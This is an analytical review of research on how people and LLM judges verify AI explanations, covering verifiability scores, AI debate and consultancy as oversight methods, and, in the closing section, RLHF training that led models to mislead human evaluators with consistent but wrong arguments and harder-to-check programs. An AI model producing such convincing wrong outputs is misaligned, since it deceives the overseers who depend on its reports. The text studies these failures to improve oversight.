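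When solutions divided the problem into subproblems, people located 90.5% of the errors, nearly as many as in a chain-of-thought, but they also reported more errors that weren't there. At these rates, if 10 solutions in 100 contained an error, readers of chains-of-thought would locate between 9 and 10 of the errors and raise about 7 false alarms. Readers of subproblems would locate about 9 and raise about 19 false alarms. With an AI that is usually right, most of the difference in workload would come from false alarms.

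People's impressions were a poor guide to which format helped them check answers, so a developer who relied on a survey of those impressions could easily pick the wrong one. When asked which format made it easiest to locate an error, more people chose subproblems (13) than chain-of-thought (10). They also chose subproblems most often as the best format for critical evaluation, although it produced the highest rate of false alarms.

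The evidence is limited. Each person searched for errors in only one problem, so each format's results rest on at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and flawed solutions. The difference in false alarms between chain-of-thought and subproblems is a few responses. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have spotted an error in one by comparing it with a correct solution in another.

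Planted errors of this kind are also easier to find than many real ones. The researchers used wrong calculations and premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, so a careful reader could find the mistake without outside knowledge. The radiologists could not check diagnoses this way, and chains-of-thought did not help them reject wrong ones. Showing steps helps when the reader can test each one, but writing a medical inference as a separate step may not make it easier to test.

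Lim and colleagues used finished solutions, as Zhou and colleagues did in a 2025 study of how people find errors in LLM reasoning. Their results therefore do not show how well people would check an answer if they could question the model or ask it to explain a step differently.

### What it costs to withhold the verdict

The best-supported way to limit over-reliance in these studies is to show people evidence they can read for themselves and leave out the AI's conclusion, though this can make them less accurate when the AI is right. In Jain's study, raters who saw only search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI got right, about 7 points lower than raters who saw the full output with its verdict. On the sentences the AI got wrong, they were about 19 points more accurate than the other group.

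Showing raters the full output therefore works better than showing quotations alone only if the AI is right more than 19 / (7 + 19), or about 73%, of the time. This assumes that raters would respond in the same way to a more accurate AI. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences in question, so withholding the verdict made sense there.

However, people add little at the AI accuracies where showing the full output works best. By the same figures, a rater who sees the full output is right about 86% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the rater would be right about 78% of the time, less often than the AI alone. If only accuracy matters, an organisation would do better to accept that AI's answers and keep its reviewers for cases where the AI is less reliable. If the law or the organisation's own rules require a person to review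 every answer, the full output may still be the better display.

Evidence also takes time to read. In Jain's study, every form of help slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most. Unaided raters in the first round rated about 25 sentences an hour, while those who later saw search results and quotations rated about 15. The second group had harder sentences, so the evidence accounts for only part of the difference. Showing readers a few relevant quotations seems to use their time better than showing them a full list of search results, which took longer to read and did not improve accuracy.

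A compromise is to show the evidence before the AI's verdict, so that readers form their own view first. The results of the 20-minute research task make this worth trying, but none of these experiments compared showing the same verdict before and after the same evidence. Readers would still have to decide what to do when they disagree with the AI. For a calculation, they can go back to the step where their working first differs from the AI's. For a factual claim, they can compare the passages they relied on with those the AI used. Where neither is possible, they can rely only on the AI's reputation, and a record of how often it has been right on similar questions may help them more than another paragraph of reasoning.

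## Human and machine raters judging the same justifications

Testing explanations on people is slow, so many researchers have a model judge answers or arguments instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, estimate that having three people judge one explanation costs about 60 cents, while an LLM does it in two seconds for less than 2 cents. But an LLM can replace human readers in this research only if the same justifications convince and mislead both.

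### A score for verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's justifications let a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They call it balanced verifiability, and the rater can be a person or an LLM. The calculation has four steps:

1. A rater sees each question and the model's answer, without the justification, and judges whether the answer is correct.
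2. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly.
3. A rater judges the answers with the justification shown, and the researchers work out the share judged correctly in each group.
4. They average the four shares, giving each the same weight.

In the example below, a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right.

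| Model's answer | Rater without the justification | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | 40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Rejected it | 60 | 0.70 |
| Right | Rejected it | 100 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted it | 800 | 0.95 |

The score is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.71. A rater who accepts every answer judges all the right ones correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, for a score of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Plain accuracy would still rank that rater higher, with 900 of the 1,000 answers judged correctly. The rater in the table judges 898 correctly (16 + 42 + 80 + 760), including 58 of the 100 wrong answers.

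Equal weighting gives the 40 answers in the top row the same total weight as the 800 in the bottom row, so the score alone cannot show whether justifications would improve decisions in practice.

A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the earlier judgement also scores 0.5, but a higher score does not prove that the justification helped. A rater who judges every answer afresh and is right 80% of the time, with or without a justification, gets 0.8 in all four groups and so 0.8 overall. The score is therefore better for comparing sets of justifications judged by the same raters than for measuring how much one set helps.

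### People and LLMs on the same problems

Zhu and colleagues compared how 19 undergraduates and three small LLMs (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had up to four minutes per answer, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and earned more for greater accuracy. The LLMs judged all 40 answers both with and without justifications, sometimes replying immediately and sometimes writing a little reasoning first.

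The researchers measured agreement between people and LLMs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call half the answers correct, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

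The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows roughly what kappa would be if people's mistakes were unrelated to the LLMs' mistakes.

| What the LLM did | LLMs' accuracy | People's accuracy | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate reply | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
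| With justification, immediate reply | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| With justification, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

Justifications appear to have made the students slightly worse at judging and the quick LLM raters much better. The students' score fell from 83.6% to 80.9%, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The margin of error is at least 8 points either way, so justifications could have helped the students or harmed them. The students were also unusually good at this task, because only those who passed a test of checking an LLM's solutions to similar problems could take part.

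The LLMs improved so much partly because of how the researchers chose the problems. They picked the 40 answers so that an LLM's immediate judgements, without justifications, were right on half and wrong on half. This made low accuracy and near-zero agreement with people likely in the condition without justifications.

Letting the LLMs reason before replying raised agreement only when they saw no justification. Unlike the students, an LLM that has to reply immediately cannot work through the problem, but a justification already contains the working. For the rest of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues had LLM raters reason first when judging an answer alone and reply immediately when it came with a justification.

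Kappas of about 0.5 do not establish that LLMs can stand in for people, because raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if different things mislead them. If their mistakes were unrelated, raters with accuracies of 80.9% and 84.8% would both be right on about 69% of answers and both wrong on 3%, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. The observed figures are close to what unrelated mistakes would produce in every condition. The students made only 29 mistakes with justifications, too few to establish whether the LLMs made the same ones. This matters because Zhu and colleagues later used only LLM raters to study which justifications hide errors.

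### Whether better models give more verifiable justifications

The researchers scored seven models on five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. More accurate models did not generally score higher. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the small model OLMo2-7B was 56.3% accurate and scored 0.654, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was 83.3% accurate and scored 0.563.

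The difference came from wrong answers. When LLM raters had rejected a wrong answer from OLMo2-7B shown without a justification, they rejected it again 84% of the time after seeing the justification. For wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3, the figure was only 28%, so raters usually switched to accepting the wrong answer after seeing its justification.

Zhu and colleagues report the same trend on all five sets of questions, with exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on competition mathematics (0.833) while answering 90.3% of the problems correctly. Some of the lowest scores also depend on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 got 1.5% of the competition problems wrong, or three in every 200, yet those errors determined half of its score.

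Comparing models this way is difficult even with plenty of errors, because a strong model tends to fail on hard questions, where a rater would struggle whatever the justification. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgement corrects for some of this difference in difficulty, but not necessarily all of it.

Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response that raters preferred in earlier comparisons, raises a similar problem. After this training, the accuracy of Tulu 3.1, another small model, rose from 65.9% to 82.2% on school arithmetic problems. But among wrong answers that had fooled the LLM raters without a justification, the share they caught when shown one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that would reveal an error.

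This was the largest fall in eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions. The share of wrong answers that raters caught rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, and the average fall was about 0.04. The wrong answers also differed before and after training. If the trained model solves the easier problems, its remaining errors are on harder ones, so raters could catch a smaller share even if the writing had not changed.

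The paper's summary is also more pessimistic about training as a whole than its results suggest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training a model receives after learning from large amounts of text does not improve verifiability. Yet the overall score rose between the start and end of that training in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. Most of the rise came from LLM raters accepting more right answers. After reading a justification, they became slightly worse at still rejecting wrong answers that they had caught without one.

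### Rewriting justifications to expose errors

Zhu and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite the justifications of three small models without changing their answers. It restyled them in three ways, using more formal language, numbered steps or fewer words. Two further methods added information:

- Cross-checking: the LLM compared the response with other responses to the same question, noted where they differed, and rewrote the justification to show the doubtful steps.
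- Outside fact-checking: the LLM listed the claims in the justification, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judged each one, and the LLM inserted notes beside those that were false or unverifiable.

The table shows the range of changes in the score across the three models and two sets of questions of each kind.

| Rewriting method | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language | −0.040 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
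| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| Fewer words | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Cross-checking | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Outside fact-checking | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Restyling did not reliably help, and it lowered the score on school arithmetic every time. Cross-checking helped with mathematics, where a faulty calculation in one attempt may conflict with a sound one in another, but it did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot tell which of several conflicting claims is true without outside information, which fact-checking by a stronger model supplied.

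These improvements do not necessarily mean that the arguments became easier to check. A note declaring a claim false is a second AI's verdict, much like the traffic light that physicians saw beside ChatGPT's advice, and the LLM raters may simply have followed that verdict. Nobody tested the rewritten justifications on people, who might ignore the notes or trust them too much.

The researchers also ranked responses by the model's own confidence, measured in three ways, and hedged the least confident by rewriting them to sound unsure. In most cases the score peaked when they hedged every response or none, although hedging only the doubtful ones was supposed to work best. The improvement was usually below 0.02.

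That result conflicts with the evidence from people. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers could better separate right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The two studies used different models and questions, and the small models in the later one may have had less informative confidence scores. People may also pay more attention to hedges than LLM raters do. The two groups may differ too in how they respond to the format of the reasoning, which strongly affected how many errors people found in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Studies that use only LLM raters cannot detect these differences.

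### How a human name changes the verdict

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found a much clearer difference between people and LLMs. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely). Half the comments contained a fallacy, an error in reasoning such as claiming something must be good because it is natural. The researchers either told each participant that all the comments came from one kind of author or said nothing about their source. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

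The table gives average ratings, with the three LLMs combined.

| Stated author | People, fallacious | People, sound | LLMs, fallacious | LLMs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 2.40 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 3.38 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 2.36 | 3.18 |

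Naming a human as the main author raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by almost one point, but barely changed their ratings of sound ones. Naming an AI made little difference compared with no label. People who believed a human was the main author finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they read less critically. The labels hardly changed the LLMs' ratings of fallacious comments.

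Without a label, however, people rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones, a wider gap than any of the three LLMs produced. The LLMs may also have a small bias against sound comments labeled "AI". All three rated these 0.21 to 0.33 points lower than sound comments labeled "human", although none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

People reading an AI's explanation usually know that it came from an AI, and when the arguments were labeled as coming from an AI, people's ratings of fallacies were fairly close to the LLMs'. The difference between human and LLM ratings would matter more if someone presented an AI's argument as their own, because people would then rate fallacies more leniently, and an LLM rater would not predict that leniency.

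People and LLMs also missed different errors. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, and false dilemmas, which present two options when there are more, while LLMs were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people and LLMs could therefore check each other's judgements. But a developer who used LLM ratings to find the fallacies most likely to fool people would pick the wrong ones.

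### When the LLM is the stricter judge

Lee and colleagues compared people with a much newer LLM, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They studied models that explain why an image does or does not persuade viewers to do something, such as make coffee at home. For 300 explanations, three people and GPT-6 Astra judged whether the image supported the explanation's claims.

| | Majority of people accepted | Majority of people rejected |
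|---|---|---|
| LLM accepted | 238 | 9 |
| LLM rejected | 33 | 20 |

The LLM and the human raters disagreed on 42 explanations, and the LLM was stricter on 33 of them. Lee and colleagues therefore describe it as a conservative judge that could be useful for screening. However, people accepted 271 of the explanations and rejected only 29, so there were far more explanations on which the LLM could be too strict than too lenient. It rejected 12% of the explanations that people accepted, but it accepted 31% of those that people rejected, which are the ones a screen for unsupported explanations is meant to catch.

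GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority on 86% of explanations. A judge that accepted every explanation would have agreed on 90%, but it would have missed all the ones the majority rejected. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.41 for GPT-6 Astra and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

The LLM's stricter ratings aren't necessarily wrong. The researchers instructed it to read any text in the image exactly, because AI-generated images often contain garbled signs. A person may read the intended slogan without noticing that the letters don't spell it. The LLM's strictness could be an advantage in measuring whether an explanation is accurate, but it is a source of error in predicting whether people will accept the explanation.

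### Choosing between a person and an LLM

Agreement between LLM and human raters also depends on the question. Lee and colleagues asked, on a separate sample, whether an explanation's text supported the verdict attached to it, and an LLM's answers matched people's almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.992. Kappa was only 0.145 when an earlier LLM judge rated whether the image supported the explanation. Better instructions, worked examples and a newer model together raised this to 0.418. People agreed with one another almost perfectly about the text but less well about the images. An LLM can most safely replace a person on questions where people rarely disagree and where researchers have confirmed that it gives the same answers as people.

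An LLM can also be the right rater when accuracy has an independent standard, as in mathematics, and the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. In that case, it doesn't need to make the same mistakes people make. If the intended reader is an LLM, the natural rater is also an LLM, preferably the same model with the same instructions.

To measure whether an explanation will mislead people, researchers need to predict human mistakes. When most judgements are right, overall agreement between people and LLMs is weak evidence that LLMs can predict those mistakes. A more informative test would give both the same wrong answers with the same justifications, and compare which ones each accepts. It would need many more than 19 people, with the same knowledge as the eventual users.

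## Human and machine judges of AI debates

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or an LLM, decides which is right. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so an opponent could expose errors the judge would otherwise miss. Showing raters two opposed outputs did not help them in Jain's fact-checking experiment, but other studies have had more success with debates.

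Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is the closest of these designs to an ordinary persuasive explanation, because the judge hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Recchia and colleagues note that in one of these experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

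### Debates about little-known science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people and eight LLMs, and consultancy on people and one of those LLMs. They wrote 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as 3D-printed organs. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. For example, one question paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

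The researchers first asked people about the general topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Roughly half held a false belief, and where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly removed some responses. The false statements were consistent with the false beliefs, so people who held those beliefs usually started with the wrong answer.

The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them and the consultancy result from 80. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

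| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Consultants changed more readers' minds than debates did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. People who read debates were over three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Consultancy also raised readers' confidence more than debate did, without improving their accuracy.

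The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. Another 232 people, in two groups, read the same kind of debate before taking part in a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 points after the debate in one group and by 4 in the other. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5. In the main group, people with a false belief happened to start unusually low, at 20.0%, compared with 30% to 38% in the discussion and consultancy groups. They reached 44.4% after the debate, which is still worse than guessing.

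Style can also sway the judges of a debate. In an experiment with 369 people, rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

### Why a better-informed judge gains less

The LLM judges started with far more right answers than the people did. The table shows results for the five commercial models when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

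| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
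| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably knew most of the facts from training, which left little room for improvement.

The effect of the starting point is easy to calculate. If a judge starts with a share s of right answers, then:

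change in accuracy = (1 − s) × share of wrong answers corrected − s × share of right answers abandoned

With the rates for people in the table, accuracy rises by 16 points from a start of 41.3%. From a start of 85%, the same rates would lower accuracy by almost 4 points (0.15 × 35 − 0.85 × 10.5 = −3.7). We would therefore expect more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point fall even if it responded to debate exactly as these people did. In practice, people who knew 85% of the answers would probably abandon correct answers less often than these people did.

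The paper's title is therefore too broad. Four of the five commercial models corrected wrong answers about as often as people did, or more often, and abandoned right answers less often. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, corrected a smaller share of its mistakes than people did. However, each model had at most 30 wrong answers, and these covered fewer than 30 different questions because each model judged nearly every debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed.

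The models' final accuracy was also much higher, at 79% to 96% compared with 58% for people. Someone who only wanted right answers to these questions would choose an LLM judge, with or without a debate. But supervisors need debate most when they don't already know the answer, and these scores are weak evidence of how well LLMs would judge debates in those cases.

The researchers instructed the models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, to make their starting point more like a human's. This lowered initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised it by 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 points for GPT-4o, similar to the pooled gain for people. The other three models' accuracy barely changed. When given a false belief, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 20.2% of the time after the debate. But the instructions told models both to answer from the assigned perspective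 and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so models may sometimes have kept their answers because they were following the first instruction.

Three small open models did worse. Without planted beliefs, debate lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the smaller falls for Llama and Qwen were not significant. The order of the arguments had a large effect. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A judge that favours whichever side speaks first can do badly even when the arguments are good.

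### Panels of judges

After collecting the answers, Carro and colleagues also combined those of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The accuracy of the groups' majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

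Voting makes the gain look larger. If three people each have a probability p of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

The majority's accuracy is higher than that of each individual when individual accuracy is above one half, and lower when it is below. For example, if debate raises individual accuracy from 45% to 58%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 43% to 62%. People in these groups improved by the same 13 points, which in this example becomes a 19-point gain for the group. Voting still helps after the debate, when most people are right, but it does harm where most are wrong. Groups in which the majority held a false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after weighted voting.

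Discussing the debate in small groups did not have the same benefit. Among 127 people who did so, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although they became more confident.

The LLM panels consisted of either copies of Claude Sonnet 4 or a mixture of models, again with planted beliefs. In panels of three Claude copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 17.7%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

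The evidence for conformity is much better. When the panel did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The pattern reversed in mixed panels of three, where lone judges gave up right answers in 18.7% of cases and wrong ones in 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Variety may have helped, but the models in mixed panels also adopted the planted false beliefs less fully, so some of the judges who switched to the right answer may have gone back to what they already knew. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of personas and models.

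### An adviser who is wrong half the time

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on more familiar questions. Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed specific claims about the disease. GPT-4o cited sources in its arguments, and the judges could question it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

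In the consultancy sessions, where people heard a one-sided argument, those who started with the wrong answer switched in 74.7% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one, but those who started with the right answer kept it in only 49.3% of sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one. After consultancy, people's stated confidence was less accurate than if they had said 50% every time. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.335, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.231 after debate.

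However, consultancy does badly partly because the researchers have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The published figures imply that people ended up right in 83.9% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37.4% when it didn't. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.8 × 83.9 + 0.2 × 37.4, or about 75%, which is higher than after debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

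A one-sided explanation from a usually reliable AI can lead to better decisions than a debate that always gives equal space to the wrong answer. Debate works better when the AI is unreliable, or when it might be trying to mislead people and nobody knows how often it does so.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. Its accuracy was 69.8%, almost the same as people's, and rose to 78.5% when it was instructed to adopt the background and COVID-19 views of the human participants. Accuracy was still 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the judge's persona, so tailored arguments were not the main reason for the improvement. These are final accuracies, which can't show whether GPT-4o corrected itself without its answers from before the debate, so they don't necessarily contradict the title of the paper by Carro and colleagues.

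The personas also differed from the planted beliefs. Carro planted false beliefs that pointed directly to the wrong answer, which cut GPT-4o's initial accuracy from 86.4% to 17.7%. Rahman's personas described things like age, politics and views on masks, which often had little to do with a specific claim.

The personas also did not make the LLM a close substitute for a person. The LLM gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates, but given how accurate each was, they would have agreed in about 61% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

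### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate clearly helped some LLM judges on tasks where the judge could check the answer. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The comparison was a milder form of consultancy, in which the model defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

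The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1, the average of its scores for identifying correct solutions and wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
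|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. For the first pair, Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the judge a second consultant, but this didn't help as much as a critic did.

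They conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the criticism. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation fits all five pairs, but it is still a hypothesis because there are so few. In the pairs that improved, a single criticism provided almost all the benefit, and adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

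The tasks help explain why these results are more favourable than Carro's. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through the code to confirm it. But a reader of the supersonic debate cannot check from the transcript whether the United States banned the flights. The false side could reply, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debate may still help by mentioning something the reader half remembers, such as Concorde. Elasky's critic could also agree with a correct solution, whereas one of Carro's debaters always had to defend a false statement.

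Debate was much less useful in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where weak LLMs judged expert-level questions they could rarely answer themselves. Their accuracy rose from 19.6% alone to 49.2% with debate, but choosing at random between the two debating models' answers would have scored 50%, because the researchers had kept only questions on which exactly one of the models was right. Judges who read separate arguments from the two models scored 57.0%.

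When the two models instead tried to resolve their disagreement, the judges scored 62.1%. They almost always accepted the answer the models agreed on, so they contributed little. A judge that ignored the arguments and always sided with the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%.

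## Explanations trained to satisfy people or an automated checker

Developers had already trained most of the debaters and judges in those experiments to score well on some measure of a good answer, and that measure also shapes how a model's explanations read. Two papers from 2024 compared the effects of different measures. One rewarded models for text that people would probably approve of, and the other rewarded them for correct solutions that a smaller model could check.

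### Rewarding approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train LLMs. Developers collect people's ratings of an LLM's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the LLM so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training can reward the LLM for producing such answers.

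Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with small models that are now old. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

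For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on chatbot users' general preferences and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar texts. For the programs, they used a simple automatic reward in place of human approval, given when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| | Questions, general preferences | Questions, judgements of similar arguments | Programs |
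|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With one of the reward models, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

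If correctness did not change at all, the figures also show which mistakes became more common, as a share of all outputs:

extra wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

extra right outputs rejected = (rise in error rate − rise in approval) / 2

For programs, this means evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 14 percentage points more often and rejected right ones almost as often as before. For questions where the reward was based on similar arguments, they accepted wrong answers about 11 points more often and rejected right ones about 5 points more often.

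Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence looked more authoritative, and its logical errors were subtler. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated structure, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The LLM raters used by Zhu and colleagues also caught fewer wrong answers from some models after preference training, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

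### Doubts about the training setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the training was unrealistic. On the question task, the model received only the beginning of each text during training. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened texts as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the text, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible.

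Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text.

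Wen and colleagues' response was published with an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. In it, they say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text and many training systems cut long inputs short. They also point out that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people. But the original paper presents the setup as standard and does not mention that the reward models could not see the text.

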